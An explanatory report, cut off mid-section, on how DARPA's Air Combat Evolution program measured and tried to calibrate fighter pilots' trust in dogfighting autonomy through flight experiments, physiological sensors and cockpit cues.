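# Measuring pilot trust in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program

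## What ACE meant by trust and why it set out to measure it

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. DARPA announced it in May 2019 with the aims of automating dogfighting and measuring whether pilots trust the automation enough to use it. A dogfight is close-range air combat between aircraft within sight of each other, in which each side turns, climbs and dives to aim its weapons. DARPA uses the term "the autonomy" for the software that flies and fights the aircraft without a pilot's hands on the controls.

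DARPA chose dogfights for the program even though it expected them to be rare in future wars. According to the program's announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), a dogfight makes a good test case because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limit what can happen, even though the maneuvering is hard to predict. New fighter pilots also prove themselves in dogfights, which they learn to fight soon after they learn to take off, navigate and land. DARPA wanted the AI to train in much the same way, starting with simple one-on-one fights, while fighter instructor pilots watched from inside the aircraft.

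The plan never had the software taking over everything. On the program's web page, *ACE*, DARPA assigns the pilot the overall strategy, the choice of targets and the choice of weapons, and leaves the details of maneuver and engagement tactics to the autonomy. The pilot becomes a mission commander, who directs a group of uncrewed aircraft while the pilot's own jet fights its own dogfight. (ACE later built this split attention into its experiments, under the name "dual operational task".)

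DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- Technical Area 1 improves the autonomy's flying and fighting, for one aircraft and for small teams.
- Technical Area 2 models, measures and calibrates pilots' trust in that flying and fighting.
- Technical Area 3 scales up both performance and trust to larger battles with many kinds of aircraft.
- Technical Area 4 supplies the aircraft and other infrastructure for full-scale experiments.

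DARPA (2020) described a schedule of three phases, starting with simulation, then moving to small uncrewed aircraft, and then to full-size aircraft in 2023. Before the first phase began, DARPA ran a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials, and in August 2020 the winning software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) gave the score as five fights to none.

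The Technical Area 2 contract went to Soar Technology (SoarTech), an AI company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. SoarTech named Collins Aerospace, Raytheon Technologies and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory as its partners. The Iowa laboratory had spent more than a decade recording pilots' physiological responses in flight. SoarTech planned to measure a pilot's trust from physiological data and from how the pilot used the system, compare it with what the autonomy could do, and then adjust the trust to match.

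### The argument that trust was the main obstacle

Crewed fighters are expensive and take a long time to develop, so DARPA wanted to mix a few of them with many cheaper uncrewed aircraft that a force can accept losing, an idea it calls mosaic warfare. One pilot can command such a group only if something else handles the split-second flying, and the pilot will hand over the flying only to something they trust. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under President Obama, told Sue Halpern for The New Yorker's *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* (2022) that without trust, "the human will always be watching the A.I." and looking for the moment to take over. A pilot who does that gains no attention for the wider battle by handing over the flying.

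In solicitation HR001122S0015, issued in February 2022 to seek full-scale aircraft for Technical Area 4, DARPA wrote that the military services' cultures "tend to distrust complex autonomy". The government's public listing, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022), has only a short summary of the solicitation, but it lists both autonomous maneuvering and "trust research" as purposes of the work. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who took over as ACE's program manager in 2021, told Halpern that getting pilots to hand over the controls is "probably the paramount challenge we're trying to tackle".

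Hefron's example was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which stops fighters from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. During testing, the system sometimes pulled up for no reason. Hefron called these "nuisance fly-ups" and said they made test pilots wary of the system for years.

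The US Air Force put the system into service in late 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reported that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. These totals come from the manufacturer and may be out of date, since they match those on its undated product page.

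Auto-GCAS is decent evidence that distrust can outlast its cause. But the false pull-ups were real faults, and test pilots were right to be wary while they lasted. Their wariness became a mistake only when it continued after the system worked. Line pilots seem to have accepted the system fairly quickly. Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher, recalled in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots "initially" did not like a system that takes full control of their aircraft. Yet *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), which reported on the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots, found the system generally well received. Auto-GCAS is also a much smaller thing to accept than ACE, because it takes the controls briefly to prevent a crash, while in ACE the pilot hands over the whole fight.

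The claim that trust was the main obstacle is best read as the judgment of the people running the program. Neither Hefron nor the 2019 announcement offered a measurement that ranks distrust above the other difficulties, and DARPA conceded in that announcement that no AI could yet beat a human in a real jet. In 2021 Colonel Dan Javorsek, ACE's first manager, listed the challenges for AI in air combat simulation and training as performance, interfaces, infrastructure, verification and safety. Trust is not on that list, though elsewhere in the same slides Javorsek spoke of building it through increasingly realistic experiments. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced dogfights between a human-flown F-16 and the X-62A, a modified F-16 under the autonomy's control. Hefron, the program manager, was still stressing trust after that announcement. AFRL's *USAF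 Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* quoted him as saying, "We have to be able to trust these algorithms."

ACE's schedule depended on pilots' trust. Javorsek promised in 2019 that the fights would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident that the software was trustworthy in simpler ones. The program therefore needed a way to tell how confident its pilots were, and whether they had good reason to be.

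### What the words mean

The Technical Area 2 team took its terms from existing research on automation. Glenn Taylor, a senior scientist at SoarTech, presented them at a defense conference. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is therefore the pilot's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is how well the autonomy performs in a given situation. Taylor's slides include both perceived and actual trustworthiness, but perceived trustworthiness is hard to distinguish from trust, and the word is more useful if it refers only to actual performance.

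A pilot's trust can exceed the autonomy's trustworthiness or fall short of it. Over-trust leads to misuse, in which the pilot defers to the autonomy when they shouldn't, and under-trust leads to disuse, in which the pilot refuses to rely on it when they should. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a military slide deck on the website of the air-safety group ASASI, gives an example of disuse. In March 2015, a Black Hawk crew became disoriented in fog at night over the Gulf of Mexico. They had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late, and eleven people died. The deck treats the long delay in fielding Auto-GCAS as a second case of disuse.

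Calibrated trust avoids both errors because it matches the autonomy's trustworthiness closely enough that the pilot relies on the autonomy when it is the better choice and takes over when it is not. Trust and reliance can still differ. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) distinguishes reliance, the act of depending on a system, from calibration, the fit between trust and the system's capability, and holds that judging this fit requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The switch position alone therefore can't show whether a pilot who leaves the autonomy on all day is well calibrated or dangerously complacent.

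### A test with three quantities

To turn these definitions into something a computer could check during a flight, Taylor took a test from Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, who had devised it for people using a simulated drone to look for potholes. It uses three probabilities:

- reliability, the probability that the autonomy succeeds at the task
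- capability, the probability that the pilot succeeds at the same task by hand
- estimate, the pilot's own guess at the autonomy's reliability, which stands for the pilot's trust

Over-trust means the pilot estimates the autonomy's reliability to be higher than their own capability when it is actually lower. Under-trust is the reverse, in which the pilot estimates it to be lower when it is actually higher.

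Suppose a pilot would win a certain kind of fight 70% of the time, the autonomy would win it 50% of the time, and the pilot believes the autonomy would win it 80% of the time. The pilot leaves the autonomy in control because 80% is more than 70%. Over a hundred such fights, that decision results in about twenty fewer wins. If the pilot's estimate were 65% instead, it would still be 15 percentage points too high, but it would be below 70%, so the pilot would correctly take over. The table shows both cases and two more.

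| Reliability | Capability | Estimate | What the pilot does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | relies on the autonomy | over-trust |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.65 | takes over | estimate too high, choice right |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | takes over | under-trust |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | relies on the autonomy | estimate too low, choice right |

Okamura and Yamada began with a stricter definition, in which any estimate above the true reliability counts as over-trust. They added capability because a person's estimate can't be observed directly, but their reliance on the machine can. The looser definition suits a cockpit, where the decision is what matters. Its weakness is that a wrong estimate can be harmless only by luck. If the pilot with the estimate of 0.65 is tired or meets a better opponent, and capability drops to 0.6, that estimate becomes over-trust even though the autonomy hasn't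 changed.

Taylor's version also leaves out self-confidence. Okamura and Yamada compare the person's estimate of the machine with the person's estimate of themselves, which they treat as self-confidence, but Taylor's slide uses the person's actual capability instead. This matters when a pilot is overconfident. Suppose the autonomy's reliability is 0.8 and the pilot knows it. The pilot's capability is 0.7, but the pilot believes it is 0.9 and so takes over. This is under-trust by the original test but not by Taylor's, because the estimate of 0.8 is above the capability of 0.7, even though the pilot has made the worse choice. More information about the autonomy would do little for this pilot, because the error is in the pilot's view of their own flying.

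The pilot is also the mission commander, so taking over the dogfight might win it and still be a mistake if the pilot loses track of the wider battle. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying a person's capability by a factor below one when that person has a second task. With a factor of 0.8, a pilot's capability of 0.7 would count as 0.56, and an autonomy with a reliability of 0.6 would become the better choice even though the pilot is the better dogfighter. Choosing the factor requires a judgment about how much the rest of the mission is worth. Taylor's slides don't include such a factor.

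Researchers can infer from the pilot's choice roughly how the estimate compares with the pilot's self-confidence, but not whether the autonomy is better than the pilot. In the pothole experiment, the researchers set the drone's reliability themselves, at 90% in good weather and 50% in bad. In a dogfight, the odds change from second to second with the positions of the two aircraft, and Taylor proposed that a separate assessor estimate them from the autonomy's past performance in similar situations.

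### Increasing trust and calibrating it

DARPA set two different goals for trust. The summary on its program page begins with the aim to "increase trust in combat autonomy", and a few lines later the agency promises to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" that trust. The second phrase dates from the start of the program, when Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* quoted it from the program announcement in May 2019.

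For a pilot who under-trusts, both promises call for raising trust. If reliability is 0.8, capability is 0.7 and the pilot's estimate is 0.6, calibration requires raising the estimate. If service cultures distrust autonomy, as DARPA held, most pilots might be in this position and the two promises would seldom conflict. But that is an assumption about pilots that the measurements were supposed to be able to disprove. For a pilot who already trusts too much, calibration means lowering trust. Taylor told the conference that a system must sometimes tell its user to trust it less, which the slides call "counterintuitive".

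A charitable way to reconcile the promises is to improve the autonomy and let trust rise with it. If the Technical Area 1 teams raised reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, the over-trusting pilot with an estimate of 0.8 would become perfectly calibrated without changing that estimate. But that depends on the engineering, because a cockpit display can change only the estimate. If capability is 0.7 and reliability is still 0.5, a display that raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 increases trust but turns a right decision into a wrong one.

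## How ACE tested whether pilots trusted the autonomy

ACE's test design, the dual operational task, gives the pilot a second job while the autonomy fights. The pilot does a simulated version of the mission commander's job that DARPA has in mind for pilots, so every look at the dogfight takes time away from the wider battle. Without the second job, most pilots would probably watch the dogfight constantly whether or not they trusted the software, and researchers would learn very little about trust from how much they watched.

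A made-up example shows why the mission job helps. Suppose a pilot loses one point on the mission job by looking at the autonomy, and saves 20 points by catching a mistake in time. Looking is worthwhile only if the pilot thinks the chance of catching a mistake is greater than one in 20. A pilot who puts the chance at one in 100 should keep working, while one who puts it at one in five should look. Without the mission job, pilots would lose no points by looking, so both should look all the time and researchers couldn't tell them apart.

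This works only if the pilot takes the mission job seriously. A pilot who treats it as a computer game added to a real dogfight will look up often, because a poor score hardly matters. If the job is too hard, the pilot may not have time to look up, and researchers could mistake that for trust.

### The simulator and the jet

ACE studied pilots' trust on the ground and in the air. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a fight exactly and let the autonomy lose without endangering anyone, so they can make some fights go well and others badly and see whether the pilot's behavior changes. In late January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School hosted a simulator event, the ACE Trust Capstone. Its purpose was "to gauge pilot-agent alignment", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). SoarTech also built a cockpit display in virtual reality,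 which Taylor presented in 2022.

Trust by definition involves vulnerability, and pilots in a simulator have little at risk. A pilot who leaves a bad autopilot on loses only a simulated aircraft. Pilots also don't feel the turns, so they miss much of what would make someone in a real jet reach for the controls.

For live flights, the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory used the L-29 Delfin, a two-seat jet trainer. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls, following the AI's decisions, while the evaluation pilot experienced the flight as if the AI were flying, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* (2021). Researchers in other fields call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, because a hidden or disguised human does the machine's work. This setup let ACE collect trust data in a real jet by March 2021, well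 over a year before its software first flew an F-16.

A drawback of testing in the L-29 is that a safety pilot could take control at any time, and could presumably decline to carry out a dangerous command. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer with a doctorate from the University of Iowa, said that an ACE pilot in a real fight is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. An evaluation pilot who stayed calm and kept working in the L-29 might have trusted the safety pilot in front more than the software. The tests therefore probably made pilots look more trusting than they would be alone with the autonomy. This affects comparisons between fights less, since the safety pilot was there for all of them.

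The Iowa laboratory still used simulated autonomy in later live flights. Some of these flights were for an experiment on correcting pilots' attention. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes the experiment.

The laboratory had its own system for monitoring pilots in flight, the Cognitive Assessment Tool Set (CATS). Aircrew wear sensors that can measure the electrical activity of the heart, brain, muscles and eyes, along with breathing, sweating and skin temperature. The L-29 adds an eye tracker and an F-35 helmet display that records head movements. According to the Operator Performance Laboratory's *CATS in a Nutshell* (2020), the system also logs button presses and the state of the aircraft, and sorts all the data by time. Researchers can therefore check what the two aircraft were doing when a pilot's heart rate jumped or the pilot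 pressed a switch. They need that context because factors other than trust can affect every measure ACE used.

### Paddling off

Paddling off, or disengaging the autonomy with a switch on the control stick, is the easiest behavior to record. The most obvious reason for it is that the pilot stopped trusting the autonomy and expected to do better by hand, but a pilot might also paddle off because the maneuvers made them feel sick, a safety rule required it, or they wanted to fly.

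A pilot who repeatedly switches off the autonomy in fights it is winning may trust it too little, or may be testing its limits to calibrate that trust. A pilot testing the limits might take over, fly into a worse position, and hand the jet back to see whether the autonomy can recover. Handing over a jet in trouble takes some trust, and the pilot learns something about when the autonomy deserves it. A simple count of disengagements would still rank this pilot among the least trusting in the experiment, and because the autonomy was doing well, the behavior would look like a clear case of under-trust.

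This problem is plausible for ACE because its evaluation pilots in the L-29 were Air Force test pilots, whose job is to find out where an aircraft stops behaving well. The pilot's next action can help separate the two explanations. A pilot who has lost trust will probably keep the controls until the fight is over, while one who is probing will give them back quickly. Researchers can also replay the cockpit video after landing, stop it at each press and ask the pilot the reason for it.

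A pilot who never disengages the autonomy may trust it or may be too busy to notice that it is losing, so their trust is even harder to judge. Disengagements are also likely to be rare. If a pilot flies nine fights without pressing the switch, the researchers can't tell from disengagements whether trust rose or fell.

### Cross-checks

Eye tracking offers far more data, because a pilot can make dozens of cross-checks in a single fight. A cross-check is a look away from another task to see what the autonomy is doing. In the dual operational task, a pilot who trusts the autonomy should spend less time on cross-checks.

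One simple ratio is the time a pilot spends looking at the autonomy divided by the total time. A pilot who looks for 12 seconds of a 60-second fight would score 0.2. But a single 12-second stare and twelve one-second glances give the same score, even though the stare suggests that something alarmed the pilot and the glances look more like routine scanning.

Pilots also cross-check for reasons unrelated to distrust. They learn to scan their instruments early in training, and a mission commander needs to know where their own jet is. A pilot might look up as often for a clever maneuver as for a clumsy one. In a real jet, the pilot can feel a hard turn without looking up, so the eye tracker will miss some of the monitoring.

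A pilot with calibrated trust should still do some cross-checking, and should do more when the fight starts to go badly. Whether a pilot checks more when the autonomy performs worse is therefore more informative than how often the pilot checks on average over a whole flight.

Head movements give a cruder version of the same information. The Iowa system calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. In the simplest case, the entropy is 2 bits if a pilot's head points in each of four directions for an equal time, and 0 if it stays in one direction. The Operator Performance Laboratory treats head-motion entropy as a measure of fatigue, situation awareness and focus of attention, so a change could reflect any of the three. Trust is only one of the things that affect where a pilot focuses.

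### Workload and the mission job

The argument for measuring workload is that a pilot who doesn't trust the autonomy keeps mentally fighting the dogfight while also trying to manage the wider battle. If trust rises, the pilot can leave the dogfight to the autonomy, and their workload should fall. The Iowa system can estimate workload in real time from physiological signals, so researchers don't have to interrupt the pilot to ask.

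A pilot's heart also speeds up because of hard turns, heat, fear or a difficult moment in the mission task. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, left physiological measures of trust out of a US Army study because, they argued, such measures track the body's arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. Even workload is hard to measure in flight. *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight* (2024), a study of six Army helicopter pilots in simulated flights, started from the premise that accurate assessment during complex maneuvers "remains challenging".

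Automation also deprives the laboratory of one of its better measures, how smoothly a pilot moves the controls. The Iowa system can calculate this smoothness, which the laboratory says is strongly related to stress and overload, but evaluation pilots produce no such data until they disengage the autonomy and take the controls.

Colton Thompson, a master's student of the laboratory's director, Tom Schnell, studied part of this problem in the thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (2022). Thompson aimed to find which phases of air combat raise or lower the pilot's workload while an AI flies, considering the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's tasks and the information on the displays. If workload always rises when the enemy gets close, researchers should compare a pilot's workload only between moments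 at similar distances. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a close fight for a loss of trust. The thesis's public abstract gives these aims but no results, so it doesn't establish how much distance affects workload.

A pilot who trusts the autonomy has more attention for the wider battle and should do better at the mission job. But a pilot who trusts it far too much will do just as well, at least until the autonomy loses the dogfight. Scores will also rise as pilots get used to the job, so an improvement from the first fight to the last might come from practice rather than greater trust.

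### The nine-pilot flight experiment

The main published test of these measures is by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. They asked whether a computer could measure a pilot's trust during a dogfight, rather than by questionnaire afterward. Nine evaluation pilots took part in the experiment, which had nine live-flight vignettes, or short combat scenarios. In each, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft against an adversary while the pilot monitored it and did a mission manager's task. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload in real time and performance on the task.

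The researchers found three potential indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, the cross-check ratio, and workload. They reported validating these indicators with traditional questionnaires. They also recorded performance on the mission task, but the abstract doesn't list it as an indicator.

This result is useful because a system that corrects trust in flight needs a measurement while there is still time to act on it. But the strength of the result is hard to judge. Only the paper's abstract is public, and it gives no effect sizes and no formula for the cross-check ratio. The sample was also small. With nine pilots, a simple correlation has to be above about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which is very high for research on attitudes. Several flights per pilot help to show how one person's trust changes, but they reveal little about how pilots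 in general differ. Test pilots may also be unusual in how they treat new software.

Highland and colleagues acknowledged that measured trust "still needs to be categorized as appropriate trust, overtrust, or undertrust". Even perfect cockpit sensors would measure only the pilot's estimate, one of the three quantities in Taylor's test. Researchers would still need to know the autonomy's reliability and the pilot's own capability in that situation.

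The experiment was closely connected to ACE, though DARPA may not have paid for it. According to the paper's acknowledgments, the Air Force Test Pilot School funded the experiment and provided the evaluation pilots. Highland and Schnell were at the University of Iowa, and their coauthors, Katharine Woodruff and Gianna Avdic-McIntire, were at Collins Aerospace. Both organizations were SoarTech's partners in Technical Area 2. DARPA described the Test Pilot School as supporting ACE's trust measurements, with test pilots flying the Iowa L-29s. The experiment is therefore best described as research by members of ACE's trust team, funded by the Test Pilot School. A named ACE contract partly funded the later flights by Smith and Schnell.

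### Whether questionnaires are a good check

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask pilots about it. But pilots usually answer after the fight, once they know how it ended, and give a single rating for the whole fight. They may also give the answer they think the researchers want. If researchers validate other measures by their agreement with questionnaires, these weaknesses affect those measures too.

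The Army study tested how well stated trust predicts behavior. Ranes and colleagues had 17 Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, handle four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and the computer prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. Each did four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and a 12-item trust checklist after each one.

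Aviators who were generally more inclined to trust automation reported more trust after the trials. But neither measure of trust predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt. The type of task mattered much more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

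Ranes and colleagues concluded that questionnaires alone are a poor guide to what aviators will do, and recommended measuring behavior. That seems right for predicting behavior, but it is less clear that behavior is a good measure of trust. The aviators used the automation at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so their behavior tracked neither their stated trust nor the automation's trustworthiness. They also used automation much more for managing resources than for communications. They may have trusted it more with resources, or they may have wanted to hand off that task the most.

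The Army result may not apply directly to ACE. The study was small and could have missed a moderate link between trust and behavior. Nobody was in danger, and the two levels of reliability were fairly close together. The aviators also used the checklist to rate the automation overall, but made separate decisions about four tasks. A dogfight involves one piece of autonomy and one main decision, so stated trust and behavior might match better there. Highland and colleagues reported such a match, but the Army result is a good reason to ask how close it was.

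The timing of trust ratings may also matter. Beth Hartzler, a research scientist at the defense contractor CAE USA, worked on an experiment in which people reported their trust while doing the task. Behaviors that indicated high trust were more common when people reported high trust. A rating taken during the task may therefore be a better check on the sensors than one taken after landing. In a dogfight, though, answering would be a third task that took the pilot's attention away from the other two.

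## How cockpit displays were used to correct trust

SoarTech planned to correct a pilot's trust while the fight was still going on. Taylor described a loop that repeats throughout the flight:

1. Estimate the pilot's trust from sensors and from behavior such as paddling off and cross-checks.
2. Estimate the autonomy's trustworthiness from how it performed in similar situations.
3. Compare the two, along with the pilot's own ability, to detect over-trust or under-trust.
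4. Change what the pilot sees or hears to raise or lower their trust.

A trust calibration cue is a display or sound that prompts the pilot to rely on the autonomy more or less. Suppose an enemy gets behind the jet, and the autonomy's chance of winning drops to 40%. The pilot would have a 55% chance flying by hand, but is busy with the mission job and hasn't looked up. A cue should alert the pilot and prompt them to take over. If the pilot had taken over earlier, when the autonomy was the better choice, a cue should have encouraged them to hand back control.

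Taylor also mentioned changing how the AI behaves. For example, it could fly more predictably when the pilot seems nervous. SoarTech's prototype changed the display instead.

Each step needs its own data. Researchers can estimate the pilot's trust with the measures from the flight experiments, though all of those measures can give misleading results. Okamura and Yamada suggested using trial runs to estimate a person's ability. For ACE, this would mean having pilots fly similar fights by hand.

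The autonomy's trustworthiness is harder to estimate because it depends on what the enemy does next. If a display shows a 75% chance that the autonomy will win, the autonomy should win about 75 of every 100 times the display shows that figure. Checking this takes a lot of recorded fights, and fights against one opponent may be a poor guide to fights against another. The autonomy could estimate its own chances, but software that misjudges a fight will probably misjudge its chances too. A separate assessor that relies on past fights avoids this problem but has little relevant data in an unfamiliar situation. Taylor thought the solution was probably some combination of the two.

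A wrong estimate of how the autonomy is doing can be worse than no cue at all. If the assessor estimates that the autonomy is winning when it is losing, the system will classify a sensibly cautious pilot as under-trusting and encourage them to look away.

In the first phase of its work, SoarTech measured pilots' trust and tested a new display, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). As of November 2021, the next step was to compare that trust with the autonomy's capabilities and adjust it to match.

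### Constant information or occasional warnings

SoarTech's designs drew on two earlier experiments, which favored different kinds of display. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a continually updated display of a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence.

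The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. Overall reliability wasn't enough, probably because a network that is right 80% of the time might be right 95% of the time in easy conditions and 50% in hard ones, and the overall figure doesn't show pilots which rate applies. McGuirl and Sarter's abstract doesn't give the number of stalls, so it is hard to judge how much the display helped.

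*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a later experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, in which showing people the automation's confidence didn't improve their accuracy, workload or trust. The researchers suggested that confidence information might help more when people have a second task and so less time to check the automation's advice. ACE's pilots were in that position, so McGuirl and Sarter's result may still apply to them.

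Okamura and Yamada tested occasional warnings. They argued that people can get stuck at the wrong level of trust because they need new evidence to change their minds but won't get it until they change their behavior. For example, a pilot who always flies by hand never sees that the autonomy has improved. Another reason to avoid constant information is that watching it can add to a person's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out.

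In their pothole experiment, 194 people flew the simulated drone online. At each checkpoint, they chose whether to inspect the road themselves or leave it to the drone. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm cut the drone's reliability from 90% to 50%, and a gauge on everyone's screen showed the drop. People in four of the five groups also got a cue if they chose the drone at least twice in three checkpoints during the storm. The cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The researchers analyzed the 116 people who finished at least 15 checkpoints, since the other 78 had flown off course and run out of time.

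| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% |

People should have inspected by hand during the storm, since they were right 86% of the time and the drone was right only 50% of the time. The gauge alone barely changed what they did. The written message worked best, perhaps because it was the only cue that mentioned the choice they had to make. People who saw it were also significantly better at telling damaged road from intact road than people who saw no cue. Their overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% without a cue, but that difference could be due to chance.

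The summary in Taylor's slides, that any kind of cue improved calibration compared with no cue, overstates the experiment's results. All four groups with cues did more inspections by hand once the storm began, but only the group with the written message did significantly more than the group without cues. Even that group left 37% of its inspections to a drone that performed no better than chance.

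The experiment tested only over-trust, so it doesn't show whether a cue can lead a wary person to rely on a machine more. The cue also appeared after a person had made a poor choice more than once. Participants could do better at the next checkpoint, but a pilot warned that late may already have lost the fight.

### SoarTech's virtual-reality cockpit

SoarTech also interviewed pilots and studied existing fighter displays. Based on the interviews, the team focused on safety, the autonomy's performance and the state of the fight, and designed a cue for each. Pilots saw the cues in a virtual-reality headset, along with the speed, altitude and heading that a fighter helmet would show. An orange ring meant the autonomy was flying, and a green one meant the pilot was.

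The helmet display kept the cues in view even when pilots turned their heads. This is convenient for a pilot doing two jobs, but it makes trust harder to measure. Pilots who can follow the dogfight on the display have less need to look away from the mission job, so cross-checks could fall without any change in trust.

The situation indicator showed the autonomy's estimate of whether it was offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was heading. Pilots found it useful, but some wanted to see it only when the jet was on the defensive, which fits Okamura and Yamada's idea of showing cues only when they are needed. However, a pilot looking at a blank space can't tell whether the fight is going well or the indicator has failed.

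Another cue showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, so "W30: 75" meant a 75% chance. SoarTech found this number hard to compute and concluded that it had to be reliable to be useful. Even if the estimate were perfect, a 20% chance could mean either that the autonomy is about to lose or that neither side is likely to win soon. The pilot also can't tell from the number whether they would do any better flying manually.

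The maneuver warning showed the direction and strength of a turn some seconds before the autonomy made it. It used a symbol and tones, and a voice warned the pilot if the predicted g-force was above a threshold. This cue wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated the prototype. SoarTech expected it to be more useful in a real jet, where a pilot reading a map would feel a hard turn.

The team also learned that its displays depended heavily on the companies that built the autonomy. SoarTech needed them to supply assessments of the fight, predictions of the next maneuver and ratings of trustworthiness, but different companies' software didn't produce equivalent data. This dependence is awkward because a cue must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the autonomy, and much of the evidence for doing so would have to come from the companies that built it.

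The autonomy also reassessed the fight faster than a pilot could read, often several times a second. SoarTech concluded that a display has to slow these changes down, but this also delays bad news. If the display shows an average over the last four seconds, a sudden drop from 80% to 40% will appear as 60% two seconds later. Without smoothing, the number would flicker, and a pilot might reasonably think the software was confused. Taylor warned that a display can damage trust even when the autonomy performs well.

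Taylor called these "early findings". They mostly cover whether pilots liked the cues and whether the cues worked technically. The slides don't include the number of pilots or any measurement of whether the cues led pilots to rely on the autonomy at better times.

### The attention calibration flights

In the flights that ACE partly funded, Smith and Schnell tested an attention calibration system, which aims to help pilots balance watching the autonomy with their other tasks. Pilots flew live combat maneuvers while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. The pilots also did other tasks related to the fight, with and without the system. The researchers measured where pilots looked, how they held their heads, their workload, their task performance and their trust.

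With the system, pilots performed better on their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The drop in workload is encouraging because frequent interruptions could easily have made them busier. The paper's abstract doesn't give the number of pilots, the size of the improvements or what triggered the system's alerts. The trigger matters because reminding pilots to look up every ten seconds would help them divide their time, but the system could help them judge when the autonomy needs watching only if it responded to how the fight was going.

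Higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. The increase was probably an improvement if the pilots in these flights began by trusting the autonomy too little, but if they already trusted it enough, the system may have made them complacent. Better scores on the other tasks don't show which happened, since complacent pilots can score well too.

A better test would include some fights that the autonomy handles well and some that it handles badly. A system that calibrates trust should raise it in the good fights and lower it in the bad ones, so average trust might not change. The abstract reports only that trust increased overall. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends that experiments measure calibration instead of trust alone, along with how well people recover after the system makes an error.

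Pilots may also have come to trust the alerts more than the autonomy. If alerts reliably come when a pilot needs to look up, the pilot can sensibly look up less at other times. But the pilot will then be slower to notice a problem that triggers no alert. Researchers could measure this by deliberately withholding an alert and timing how long the pilot takes to find the problem.

### The Army's test of displays and handoffs

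An Army experiment examined in more detail how displays affect trust, though on a computer and without any danger. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators simultaneously perform the same four kinds of task as in the study by Ranes and colleagues, with fuel as the resource to manage. A computer model estimated each aviator's workload from the state of the tasks. Automation could take over a task when the estimate was too high and return it to the aviator when the estimate was too low.

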